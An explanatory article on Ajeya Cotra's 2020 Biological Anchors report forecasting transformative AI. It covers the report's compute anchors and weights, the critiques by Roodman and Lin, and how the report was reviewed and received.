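# How the 2020 Biological Anchors Report on AI Timelines Was Received and Reviewed

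## What the report claimed and how it reached its readers

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* is a draft report that Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, released in September 2020. It estimates when artificial intelligence will change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters call such AI transformative AI, or TAI, and an estimate of its arrival date an AI timeline. Cotra's median date was about 2050. Readers soon shortened the title to "Bio Anchors", and for several years most arguments about AI timelines among people worried about AI risk began with it.

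Cotra used economic growth to make the definition concrete. The world economy doubles roughly every 25 years. With transformative AI in wide use, it would double in about two and a half years, growing something like 20 to 30% a year. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, she explained that she then narrowed the question to one she could calculate. She asked when somebody could afford the computation to train a single model that would speed up growth that much if it were copied and used everywhere. Transformative AI might come sooner, say through many specialised systems working together, or later, if developers had the computing power but lacked the right data or training environments.

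Open Philanthropy wanted to know when transformative AI might arrive because the answer affected which projects it should fund. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the organisation, had written in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of it arriving by 2036. If that estimate held up, it made sense to put more money into AI risk and to work with people who were already machine-learning researchers. If transformative AI was unlikely for 30 years or more, Cotra told Filan, slower projects such as education for high school students would look better.

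Others had based AI forecasts on biology before Cotra. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would come in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, writing around 2000, each predicted the late 2020s. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) traces Cotra's method back to these three, who all worked from the number of operations per second in a human brain. Cotra thought such forecasts left out most of the computation required. A computer fast enough to run a brain is no use without the right program, and finding that program by training takes far more computation than running it.

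### How much computation training would take

The unit throughout is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training one model. Cotra's central question was hypothetical: if developers had to build a transformative model with the methods of 2020 and a few years of effort, how much training compute would they need? Her answer is a probability distribution, the requirements distribution, and it covers about 22 orders of magnitude. (An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.)

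Nobody had trained such a model, so she had no direct measurement. She did have one example of a general intelligence, the human brain, and there are several ways to count the computation that produced it. The report uses six of these counts, which it calls anchors, and three of them share most of their reasoning.

Those three, the neural network anchors, begin with the size of the brain. Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that the brain performs around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, assuming that each synapse fires about once a second and each firing is worth one to ten FLOP. Cotra assumed a transformative model would need ten times as much computation, 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. She reasoned that the model would not have to match a person at everything, which might reduce the computation by a factor of ten, but that human designs tend to be roughly a hundred times less efficient than evolved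 ones, citing the comparison of cameras with eyes. She then used the ratio of computation to parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) in existing networks to estimate that the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

A bigger network needs more data. Cotra used this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the computation the model does per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much as a person processes in one second, which for a language model is three or four words of text. P is the number of parameters. K and α are constants she estimated from theory and from existing models. α is about 0.8, so the number of data points grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters. H is the horizon length, the amount of experience the model needs before it gets one useful signal about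 how well it is doing.

The three anchors differ mainly in horizon length, H. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback on each prediction immediately. A program that plays a ten-minute game of StarCraft and gets feedback only on whether it won has a horizon of ten minutes. An animal whose only feedback is whether it reproduced has a horizon of years. Cotra did not know which of these transformative AI would resemble, and she called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She therefore split the range into short, medium and long horizons, with midpoints of about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year.

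At 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, a data point 32 seconds long takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so Cotra's short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP is enough for about 30 trillion data points. With a one-year horizon, each data point takes a million times more compute, which accounts for six of the seven orders of magnitude between the short-horizon and long-horizon medians.

One argument for long horizons is that the ability to learn a complicated new skill over months may be what makes people economically valuable, and natural selection may have needed whole lifetimes of feedback to produce it. But learning to predict text might teach a model most of what it needs, and developers can break long tasks into pieces or have people grade the steps, which would favor short horizons. Real training would mix horizons, and the result depends heavily on the mix. Cotra tried a simple version in which a fixed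 share of the data goes to the skills with the shortest horizons, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. The effective horizon came out at 4.4 years with a share of 20% and 15 minutes with a share of 80%.

The lifetime anchor counts the computation one brain performs while growing up. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds (about 32 years) performs 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepMind had already used a tenth of that on AlphaStar, its StarCraft program. Cotra thought machines learn much less efficiently than children, since GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, was trained on the equivalent of about 100 human lifetimes of text. She therefore moved the median up to 10²⁷ FLOP, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words.

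She then made a correction that raised it again. AlphaStar's training run cost only around a million dollars, so if a run not much bigger could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have done it already. She therefore gave no probability to anything under 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of everything between there and 10²⁷. The correction removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, which raised its median to 10²⁸, and about 10% of the short-horizon distribution, but barely changed the other four.

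For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the brain-sized computation but assumed a horizon of one year or more and only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Evolution searched through compact genomes rather than all possible brains, so researchers might do the same. Cotra was sceptical, partly because a mouse genome is about as large as a human one. If genome size determined the cost of training, a mouse-like model that could learn new games quickly should have cost only about $2 million to train, but nobody had produced one.

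The last anchor, evolution, requires the most computation. Cotra multiplied the about 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by 10²⁵ FLOP per second for all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment, which gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. The per-second figure assumes that the typical ancestor was something like a tiny worm.

| Anchor | What Cotra counted | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to about age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
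| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, genome-sized parameter count | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
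| More than all of these | No estimate | None | 10% |

### How Cotra weighed the anchors

The weights are judgements, and Cotra presented them that way. She started with the largest estimate, the computation of all evolution, and thought it about 90% likely that this much or less would be enough, because machine learning had already matched some evolved abilities with a minute fraction of the computation. She calculated that AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than one second of evolutionary history. She wrote that a reader could defend leaving 25% instead of 10% for "more than all of these", but she did not see how anyone would defend 50%.

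Next she put 80% on the long-horizon anchor's compute estimate, or less, being enough. She regarded long horizons as a naive default that erred on the cautious side, and she thought a reasonable person could go as low as one third. She divided the 80% among the five anchors in the table that required the least compute, giving medium horizons the largest share. Cotra's text gives short horizons 20% and long horizons 15%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reversed these two weights in its widely used 2022 visual guide to the report.

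Cotra told Filan that almost all the criticism she had received by 2021 was about these weights. Some people told her that the lifetime anchor would work, and others that nothing smaller than the evolution anchor would. She had found that the median date stayed roughly the same if she weighted every anchor equally, or if she kept only the three neural network anchors. But equal weights gave quite different probabilities of TAI within five or ten years, the part of the forecast Open Philanthropy cared about most, and Cotra acknowledged that these probabilities were less robust than the median.

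### When somebody could afford it

GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and the medium-horizon median is more than eleven orders of magnitude higher. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap. Barnett (2022) pointed out in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* that she had spent much less time on these trends than on the requirements distribution.

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. According to Hadshar (2023), *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra assumed that this compute would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. Later data showed that pace to be much too slow. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by about six orders of magnitude. For spending, she assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and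 that this amount would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. After that, it could grow only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year.

Multiply physical compute by the gains from better algorithms and the result is effective compute, which is the quantity that has to reach the requirement. The waiting time is then a division:

years to wait = orders of magnitude missing ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

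The medium-horizon median is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. At the model's starting price of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a billion dollars in 2025 buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a little under eight orders of magnitude short. A halving or doubling is 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so algorithms that improve twofold every three years close the gap by 0.10 a year, while hardware closes it by 0.12 and spending by 0.15. At the combined rate of 0.37 a year, closing the full gap of 7.9 takes about 21 years, which gives 2046. But spending would hit its ceiling in the early 2040s, and progress would slow from then on. Allowing for that moves the date to about 2048 or 2049, close to Cotra's overall median.

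The same division shows which errors change the date most. A tenfold error in the requirement moves it by just under three years (somewhat more once spending has hit its ceiling), while a yearly gain twice as large as assumed would halve the wait.

For each year, Cotra's program calculated how much effective compute the largest developer could buy and what share of the whole requirements distribution lay at or below that amount. She put 10% of the distribution above every anchor, and assumed that in those cases transformative AI would not arrive this century.

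### Why sources quote different dates

Epoch AI gives the model's output as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Hadshar gives the same figures except for 46% by 2050. Rounding or another run of the simulation would explain the difference.

The curve crosses 50% in 2052. Cotra rounded that to 2050 for her own median, to avoid suggesting more precision than she had, and both years have been cited since. Other summaries gave slightly different figures, though their writers did not disagree about what she had found. Karnofsky's 2021 summary for general readers, *Forecasting transformative AI*, gave a chance above 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, used the unrounded figures: 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. His follow-up four years later, *What Happened With Bio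 Anchors?*, gave 2053 in a comparison with a successor model.

The two common figures for 2036 are 18%, which is the model's output, and 15%, which is Cotra's own estimate. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for the early years, because obstacles outside the model, such as regulation or a shortage of suitable training data, could delay transformative AI even when the computation was affordable. She thought they were too low for dates far in the future, because by then researchers would probably have found routes to transformative AI that do not depend on scaling up the methods of 2020.

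Her stated uncertainty was much wider than any of these gaps. Alongside the best guess she published a conservative and an aggressive forecast, and she regarded anything from 2% to 45% by 2036 as defensible, with medians from about 2040 to about 2090. Few of the people who later quoted "2050" quoted that range with it. (Cotra herself moved her median to 2040 in 2022.)

### Drafting and release

Cotra wrote the report between about May 2019 and July 2020. It grew out of conversations with two technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. She warned readers not to take the report as either man's opinion. Her colleagues at Open Philanthropy reviewed drafts.

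On 18 September 2020 she posted it on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many AI safety researchers write, under the title *Draft report on AI timelines*. The post is a few paragraphs long and links to a Google Drive folder with the report in four parts, appendices, spreadsheets and the model as Python code. Ought, a research organisation, had connected the model to its forecasting tool so that readers could compare their own estimates for the inputs.

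Cotra asked people not to share the work widely "in a low-bandwidth way", such as by posting the key graphics on Facebook or Twitter. She wrote that the conclusions did not represent Open Philanthropy's "institutional view", that many of the numbers were still changing, and that there might well be errors. She had also received comments since July that she had not yet incorporated.

This was an honest way to release unfinished work, but it left no official publication to cite. With appendices the report runs to more than 200 pages, and Epoch AI guessed that few people had read all of it, even though it had probably shaped the views of many AI safety researchers. Most readers got it second-hand. Alexander, whose essay reached a far larger audience than the Drive folder, said he had drawn on Karnofsky's summary and on one by Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on AI alignment. By July 2022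 there were so many summaries, replies and replies to replies that Aldred (2022) gathered them on a single page, *AI timelines by bio anchors*. Some of the arguments on that page address Cotra's model, while others address a simplified version that replaces the whole distribution with a single date.

### Main events, 2020 to 2026

- 18 September 2020: Cotra posts the draft on LessWrong.
- October 2020: Shah summarises it in the *Alignment Newsletter*.
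- August 2021: Karnofsky publishes his summary for general readers.
- December 2021: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, attacks the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, and Karnofsky replies.
- February 2022: Alexander's essay takes the dispute to a wider public, and Barnett posts his comment a day later.
- August 2022: Cotra publishes a two-year update with a median of 2040.
- September to November 2022: Reviews by David Roodman and Jennifer Lin appear on the Effective Altruism Forum.
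- January 2023: Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy publishes a successor model in which AI speeds up AI research.
- July 2023: Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put tournament forecasters' inputs into the model and get a median of about 2090.
- 2025: John Crox checks Davidson's model against five years of data.
- December 2025: The AI Futures Project updates its own timelines model and describes Cotra's report as one of its predecessors.
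- 2026: Alexander publishes his retrospective on what the report got right and wrong.

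## The reviews Open Philanthropy asked for

Open Philanthropy asked a small group of people to review Cotra's report, and published their reviews in a public folder. Grilo and Holm (2022), in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, listed seven reviewers in June 2022. An eighth review, by David Roodman, was added to the folder that September.

| Reviewer | Position in mid-2022 |
|---|---|
| Roger Grosse | Assistant professor of computer science, University of Toronto |
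| Sam Bowman | Visiting researcher at Anthropic |
| Julian Michael | PhD student in computer science, University of Washington |
| Rohin Shah | Research scientist on DeepMind's AGI safety team |
| Jennifer Lin | Senior research fellow, Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Independent AI safety researcher on a grant |
| Anonymous | Not public |
| David Roodman | Senior adviser at Open Philanthropy |

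Most of the named reviewers knew machine learning well, and several already worked on AI risk, Shah and Hobbhahn full time. Bowman was visiting Anthropic, which Cotra's adviser Dario Amodei had co-founded. Roodman was Cotra's colleague, so his comments are closer to an internal critique than an outside review. Grosse and Michael held ordinary university positions. None of the named reviewers worked in neuroscience or evolutionary biology, although the anchors come from those fields. The group was well suited to finding mistakes in the machine-learning assumptions, but less suited to judging whether the whole exercise made sense to people who did not already care about AI timelines.

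Roodman wrote his review in April 2020, while Cotra was still drafting the report, and Lin wrote hers in April 2022. Karnofsky linked to a set of reviews in 2021, so some of the others must have been written between those dates.

Open Philanthropy's other reports give an idea of what it asked reviewers to do. Reviewers of Tom Davidson's later report on the speed of AI takeoff said which parts they had only skimmed, summarised the method in their own words, and gave their main thoughts and their view of the report's core contributions. Davidson answered them individually. Open Philanthropy published the reviews of Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI when the reviewers agreed, and one academic economist declined. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) includes his responses and a table of each reviewer's probabilities and main objections. The published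 discussion of Cotra's reviews mentions no such replies from her.

Hardly any of that discussion concerns what Grosse, Bowman, Michael, Shah or the anonymous reviewer wrote. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist compared the reviews of several Open Philanthropy reports in 2022 and thought those of Cotra's report were mostly less critical than the rest. Grilo and Holm judged the reviewers credible but did not analyse the reviews. The arguments that other people took up came from Roodman and Lin.

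### Roodman's objection to averaging

Roodman (2021), in *Comments on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, objected mainly to how Cotra combined her anchors. (The 2021 date comes from a bibliography; the forum post announcing the review gives April 2020.) She gave some weight to several frameworks that contradict one another, then averaged their probability distributions, an approach he called "ecumenical". Roodman found this humble and practical but thought it lost information, because the frameworks are all supposed to estimate the same quantity and so ought to constrain one another.

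If several uncertain measurements of one quantity are available, he argued, Bayesian reasoning says to multiply their distributions together point by point and rescale the result so that it adds up to one. For two normal distributions this has a simple form. The combined mean is the average of the two means, weighted by precision, which is one divided by the variance. The precisions add:

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

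Suppose one anchor's estimate of the requirement is centred on 10³⁰ FLOP and another's on 10³⁶, and both are normally distributed over the exponent with a standard deviation of 2. Averaging the two distributions with equal weights leaves about 25% of the probability below 10³⁰. Nearly all of that comes from the lower half of the first distribution, since 10³⁰ is three standard deviations below the centre of the second. Multiplying them instead gives a single normal distribution centred on 10³³ with a standard deviation of 1.4, which leaves only about 2% below 10³⁰.

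The median is 10³³ either way, so someone who looked only at the median would not notice the choice. But the probability Cotra gives to transformative AI in the next 10 or 15 years depends on how much of the distribution lies at the low end, and in this example multiplying makes that share about fifteen times smaller.

Grilo and Holm's own calculations show the same effect with real forecasts. They combined a survey of AI researchers (25% by 2036), Cotra's model (18%) and a forecast by Davidson (8%) based on little more than how long people have been trying to build AI. When they combined fitted distributions by precision, which for normal distributions amounts to multiplying them, they got 8% by 2036. A weighted average of the same distributions gave 19%. For 2100 the two methods gave similar results, 77% and 74%.

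Multiplication also has an odd consequence, which Roodman himself pointed out. If two estimates are far apart, the combined estimate can fall between them, in a range that is unlikely under either one. In the example, the average has a hump around each anchor and a dip at 10³³, while the product peaks there. The result would be even odder with Cotra's most extreme anchors, lifetime and evolution, which have medians of 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹. If both had standard deviations of 2 orders of magnitude, multiplying them would give a confident estimate of about 3 × 10³⁴, even though the chance of needing that much or more would be less than one in a thousand under the lifetime anchor.

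### Rival hypotheses or repeated measurements

Several readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the review appeared, thought Roodman had misunderstood what the anchors were. One of them put it this way: Cotra gives some probability to the first achievable transformative AI looking like A, some to its looking like B, and so on. A short-horizon model and a long-horizon model can't both be the first one. Multiplying their distributions would mean assuming that both descriptions are true of the same system. Another reader said that Cotra was doing what statisticians call Bayesian model averaging, in which the probability of a result is

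P(C) = Σ P(Hᵢ) × P(C | Hᵢ)

Here C is the compute requirement and each Hᵢ is a hypothesis about how training works. The weights P(Hᵢ) add up to one.

If two surveyors measure the same mountain and get 3,000 and 5,000 metres, a figure near 4,000 is reasonable, and two measurements are better than one. But if a photograph shows either a 3,000-metre mountain or a 5,000-metre one, and nobody remembers which, 4,000 is wrong. Cotra's horizon lengths are much more like the photograph, so the commenters seem right on this point. Averaging was the correct operation for the three neural network anchors.

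The other anchors are less clear-cut. Cotra left the evolution figure unadjusted and treated it as a soft upper bound, which isn't quite a rival hypothesis about what the first system will look like. A commenter observed that she could have made it a proper estimate by dividing it by some factor for how much better human engineers are than natural selection. Another commenter suggested taking the smallest of the requirements if meeting any one would be enough, and the largest if a system had to meet all of them. The four rules give very different answers when applied to the same two independent normal distributions.

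| Rule | When it would be right | Median | Chance of 10³⁰ FLOP or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | One of two hypotheses is true | 10³³ | 25% |
| Multiply | Two measurements of one quantity | 10³³ | 2% |
| Take the smaller | Either route would be enough | 10³⁰ | 50% |
| Take the larger | Both conditions must hold | 10³⁶ | 0.07% |

Applying the "take the smaller" rule to Cotra's weights would count the same consideration twice. The rule is attractive because developers will presumably use whichever route needs the least computation, but her weights already allow for this. She chose them by asking how likely it was that a given amount of computation *or less* would be enough, so each anchor's weight is roughly the chance that it is the one that works with the least computation.

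Roodman made the mathematical point to encourage people to look for the least implausible way to reconcile two frameworks that disagree by many orders of magnitude. He did not want anyone to multiply Cotra's distributions mechanically. The commenters' reply doesn't refute his case for reconciling the frameworks. Even if averaging is the right way to handle rival hypotheses, it's fair to ask why they disagree so much and whether one better hypothesis could replace several.

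His own answer was a single framework with two levels of training. At the lower level, training adjusts the parameters of one network, much as an animal learns while it grows up. At the upper level, researchers adjust the hyperparameters, meaning the design choices that stay fixed during a run, such as the network's layout. The biological counterpart of that is evolution. One parameter-training run may include a huge number of small updates, but it counts as a single step of the search over designs. In its simplest form:

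total FLOP = number of full training runs × FLOP per run

This makes the lifetime and evolution anchors two parts of one process. Cotra's starting figures were 10²⁴ FLOP for one human upbringing and 10⁴¹ for evolution, so evolution used as much computation as 10¹⁷ upbringings. The lifetime anchor describes how much computation training takes if somebody already has the right design, and the evolution anchor adds the computation needed to find that design. Values in between are easy to produce. For example, if researchers needed a million full-sized runs of 10²⁸ FLOP each, the total would be 10³⁴ FLOP, close to Cotra's medium-horizon median. According to an abstract of Roodman's comments, he built the lower level from familiar quantities, including the number of synapses, the brain's computation per second and an effective horizon length.

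Roodman's framework is neater than six separate anchors, and it identifies the number of runs as what separates the anchors that require less compute from those that require more. It doesn't make that number any easier to estimate. Researchers might need a handful of full-sized attempts or an astronomical number, and since they try most new designs on small models first, the attempts don't all use the same amount of compute. The framework moves much of the uncertainty from Cotra's weights to the number of runs.

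### Lin on whether the algorithms would be good enough

Lin's review reached more people than the others because it won a prize. A 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism, the philanthropic movement to which Open Philanthropy belongs, drew 341 entries and gave Lin one of its three top awards, worth $20,000. The winning entry is almost certainly the review Open Philanthropy solicited, since it was titled *Biological Anchors external review* and Lin was on Open Philanthropy's list of reviewers by June. In *A review of the bio anchors report* (2022), a short post linking to the text, Lin wrote that the review dated from April and had since won the prize.

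Lin objected that the neural network designs of 2022 might never become a general intelligence, however large developers made them. Lin also argued that evolution gives no upper limit on the computation required unless someone can say what a computer would be searching through. This second objection matters mainly if those designs fall short, because developers would then need to search for new ones and the forecast would depend mainly on the evolution anchor.

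In the first objection, Lin asked why anyone should expect existing designs to be enough. One possible reason is the universal approximation theorem, which Lin said Cotra's report mentions on page 19 of its fourth part. The theorem covers feedforward networks, which pass data once from input to output and keep no memory of earlier steps. A large enough network of this kind can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Intelligence is presumably some function from inputs to outputs, so a large enough network could represent it.

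But the theorem guarantees only that suitable parameter values exist, not that training will find them. For example, a feedforward network trained on sums with a certain number of digits learns the cases it saw and not the procedure for addition, so it will fail on sums with one more digit. A network of the same type could do those longer sums correctly with the right parameters.

Lin used *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book in which Daniel Roberts and colleagues derive approximate equations for trained feedforward networks, to describe what training does find. Lin concluded that such a network, in practice, does something close to linear regression. This regression is powerful because the network can use all possible features of the data instead of a few that a programmer picked by hand. But regression is a limited way to compute an answer, because it has nowhere to store an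 intermediate result, such as the digit to carry in a long sum.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that this left out the networks people cared about. Recurrent networks do have a memory, the reader argued, and differ enormously from feedforward networks on tasks such as generating text. The reader asked why a result about the weaker design should apply to transformers, the type used in GPT-3. Lin agreed that it didn't, and said the review had not claimed it did. The review was meant only to show that the theorem was no evidence for deep learning leading to transformative AI, and to give an example of how someone might one day prove limits for other designs. Such a proof would require equations for those designs like the ones Roberts and colleagues had worked out for the simplest case.

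This is a fair defence, but it leaves the first objection resting mostly on Lin's sense of how hard the problem is. The contest judges liked the review's clarity and Lin's frankness about points of confusion, and they thought it dealt with centrally important issues. But they made a related complaint, that it concentrated on which of Cotra's arguments could be made rigorous and said too little about how to form a view in the meantime, for instance about how likely small extensions of current designs were to scale.

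### What happened when developers kept scaling

Lin's first objection has held up poorly. In April 2026, Imbue's *Learning mechanics*, an article from an AI company about the theory of neural networks, mentioned writing code, diagnosing disease and translating languages as things these networks already do. In his 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that Cotra's report had "nailed the scaling hypothesis", and that most challenges made to its assumptions at the time had turned out to be wrong. The limitation Lin described has also become less relevant, because language models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer and can keep intermediate results in that text.

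This doesn't quite refute Lin. Cotra asked about the methods of 2020, and training models to reason at length is an addition to them. Transformative AI as she defined it also hasn't arrived, so the methods could still be missing something. But Lin's doubt was much easier to defend in early 2022, before developers had shown how far the same general approach would go.

The theory Lin hoped for is still missing. Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and twelve co-authors argue in a paper that a scientific theory of deep learning is slowly taking shape. But in its article introducing the paper, Imbue says researchers still have no unified framework to explain why training works or to predict from first principles what a trained network will do. So nobody can yet derive the limits of a transformer in the way Lin suggested. The evidence against Lin's objection comes from building larger models and seeing what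 they can do.

### Why a search needs a search space

Lin's second objection concerned Cotra's use of evolution as a fallback. Cotra had argued that a developer with 10⁴¹ FLOP could at worst run a search comparable to natural selection's. Lin asked what this search would consist of, an objection that doesn't depend on how well neural networks perform.

A programmer would have to decide what counts as a candidate design, how one candidate can change into another, and what environment tests them. If the programmer defines the candidates too narrowly, the set may not include anything capable of general intelligence, in which case the search will fail however long it runs. If the definition is very broad, the set will include a suitable design, but the search may never reach it.

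A "very broad" search space can be far too large to search exhaustively. A genome of 750 million bytes is six billion bits long, and the number of possible strings of that length has about 1.8 billion digits. At one operation each, a budget of 10⁴¹ FLOP could test only 10⁴¹ of them. Evolution worked without testing every possible genome because chemistry and the way bodies develop allowed small changes to produce small improvements, often enough for selection to act on them. A programmer who wanted to repeat the process would need a search space with a similar structure, and couldn't work out how to build one from the total number of operations.

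One commenter thought Lin was taking the biology too literally, since nobody would simulate real brains in a real environment. Natural selection seldom rewards intelligence, the commenter argued, while engineers could make the search much faster than evolution by setting tasks that reward it all the time, leaving out irrelevant biology and working with abstract digital creatures. The commenter also thought it was backwards to demand a description of the eventual system before forecasting it, and compared this to waiting to see an epidemic before preparing for one.

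The argument about speed is a good reason to think 10⁴¹ is too high if the search space contains what developers are looking for, but it doesn't address whether the space does contain it, which was Lin's point. The epidemic comparison is stronger as practical advice than as a reply. People can prepare for something without knowing its details, but Cotra was using the evolution figure to say that a particular amount of computation would probably be enough, and that requires some reason to think the search would work. Lin's objection would stand even if 10⁴¹ were exactly right, unlike those of other critics, who attacked the size of the evolution estimate.

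### A disagreement about one number

When Lin posted *A review of the bio anchors report* on LessWrong, one commenter reduced the dispute to the hypothesis that the brain has some "special sauce", an architecture outside the range of current algorithms that an imitation of evolution would fail to find even with 10⁴⁴ FLOP. The commenter suggested that Lin found this about 50% likely and Cotra about 10%, and thought even 5% was generous, given the history of AI and what people know about the brain. Lin accepted this description, and replied that as long as the amount of special sauce was a free parameter, uncertainty about it might dominate the whole argument. Lin added that people who thought the amount was large could reasonably be unmoved by the rest of Cotra's calculation, and the commenter agreed.

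Cotra put 10% of her distribution above every anchor, while Lin argued for 50%, a figure Cotra could not see anyone defending. Cotra's model rules out transformative AI this century in those cases. If the other weights keep their proportions, changing this share therefore raises or lowers all her probabilities for this century by the same factor.

| Chance that every anchor is too low | TAI by 2036 | TAI by 2050 | TAI by 2100 |
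|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (the commenter) | 19% | 50% | 82% |
| 10% (Cotra) | 18% | 47% | 78% |
| 25% (Cotra's defensible limit) | 15% | 39% | 65% |
| 50% (Lin) | 10% | 26% | 43% |

With Lin's number, there is no median date this century, so nobody could keep quoting "2050". But the chance by 2036 falls only to 10%, the threshold Karnofsky had used in 2016 when he argued for putting more money into AI risk. (It falls to about 8% starting from Cotra's personal estimate of 15% instead of the model's 18%.) Open Philanthropy could have fully accepted Lin's criticism and kept most of its reason to act soon. The table also shows that the commenter's change from 10% to 5% made little difference, since the forecast had much more room to get worse than to get better.

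### Whether anyone changed their mind

In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky cited the reviews as a reason to take Open Philanthropy's work seriously. He wrote that the technical reports behind his views had received "significant external expert review." Machine-learning researchers had reviewed Cotra's report, economists had reviewed one on explosive growth, and specialists in probability had reviewed another on how to forecast AI from very little information. He acknowledged "significant points of disagreement" in some reviews, but said that no report seemed to contradict a clear consensus of experts or the literature. Speaking only for himself, he said that after the reviews he believed more strongly in his overall thesis, that this could be the most important century in history.

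Karnofsky acknowledged the limits of this evidence in the same article. He said that no field of experts studied these questions, that no robust consensus supported his claims, and that he agreed with sceptics who found the discussion small, homogeneous and insular. But without such a field, there is hardly any consensus for a report to contradict, so passing that test is weaker evidence than it first appears. He also published the article in September 2021, seven months before Lin wrote the review and a year before Roodman's comments went into the folder. The published reviews he had in mind therefore can't have included these two critiques, the most searching of Cotra's report.

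A year later, nostalgebraist argued that Karnofsky had made the reviews sound friendlier than they were. nostalgebraist was responding to another contest, in which the Future Fund, a grant-maker led by Nick Beckstead, offered prizes for arguments that would change its views about AI. nostalgebraist suggested that experts would be more willing to enter if the fund explained why the reviews Open Philanthropy already had were not enough to change its views, and that it would also help to give an example of a critical review changing the mind of someone at the fund.

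The evidence came mostly from reviews of two reports by Davidson. Nostalgebraist judged that all three reviews of his report on forecasting from limited information were strongly negative, meaning that anyone who agreed with them would not use the report's reasoning as Karnofsky did. Of three academic economists who had read the final version of his report on explosive growth, two were also strongly negative. One of them, Dietrich Vollrath, described the probability of explosive growth as "Like 0% low". Nostalgebraist found the reviews of Cotra's report mostly milder, so the complaint applies more to Open Philanthropy's use of reviews in general than to its handling of Cotra's report.

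One of the reviews of Davidson's work is also relevant to Cotra's. The economist Robin Hanson was more comfortable using a simple model to estimate medians than low percentiles, because errors in the assumed shape of the distribution affect the low percentiles most. Unfortunately, he added, the low percentiles were the main product of the analysis. Open Philanthropy also cared most about the low end of Cotra's forecast, which is the part Roodman's objection affects most.

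Davidson replied that he had written a response to every review and asked what further explanation nostalgebraist wanted. He also disputed the description "strong negative assessment" for two of the three reviews of the forecasting report. Those reviewers, he said, had mostly criticised excessive precision or the use of a single probability, and had not claimed that his estimate was too high or too low. He agreed that the two economists thought explosive growth much less likely than he did. But he found their reviews useful because they showed that he had not missed some big consideration, even if some experts still disagreed. Another commenter, Greg Colbourn, wasn't impressed by the quoted criticisms and thought transformative AI was more likely than the Future Fund estimated.

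Davidson and nostalgebraist were partly addressing different questions. Davidson had shown that he read and answered the criticism, which many authors don't do. Nostalgebraist wanted to see somebody's probability or decision change, or at least to know what would have changed it, and a set of written replies doesn't provide that.

The reviews had a few visible effects, all small. One of the judges who gave Lin the prize wrote afterwards that the review had left them less convinced by the evolution anchor as a prediction of transformative AI by 2100. Karnofsky added a note to his article saying that a report on past AI forecasts had not been reviewed, as Grilo and Holm had recommended in a draft of their critique. In 2022 Cotra moved her median ten years earlier, whereas accepting Lin's argument would have moved it later. Hobbhahn, another reviewer, also argued that year for earlier dates.

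In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran its own contest for challenges to its views on AI. In the comments on *Announcing the winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, a reader said the winning entries seemed to give reasons to worry less, and asked how much the organisation had updated. An organiser answered that Open Philanthropy did not have a single view on such questions and that different employees might have chosen different winners. Readers therefore had to look at how individuals such as Cotra revised their forecasts to see whether criticism had made a difference.

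## Readers who kept the method and moved the date earlier

Rohin Shah, whom Open Philanthropy listed as a reviewer, wrote the first long response. He posted a draft summary under Cotra's announcement on LessWrong, and in October 2020 he devoted an entire issue of his newsletter to the report. He adopted the model's output as his own forecast with a few changes, which he said he rarely did with quantitative models.

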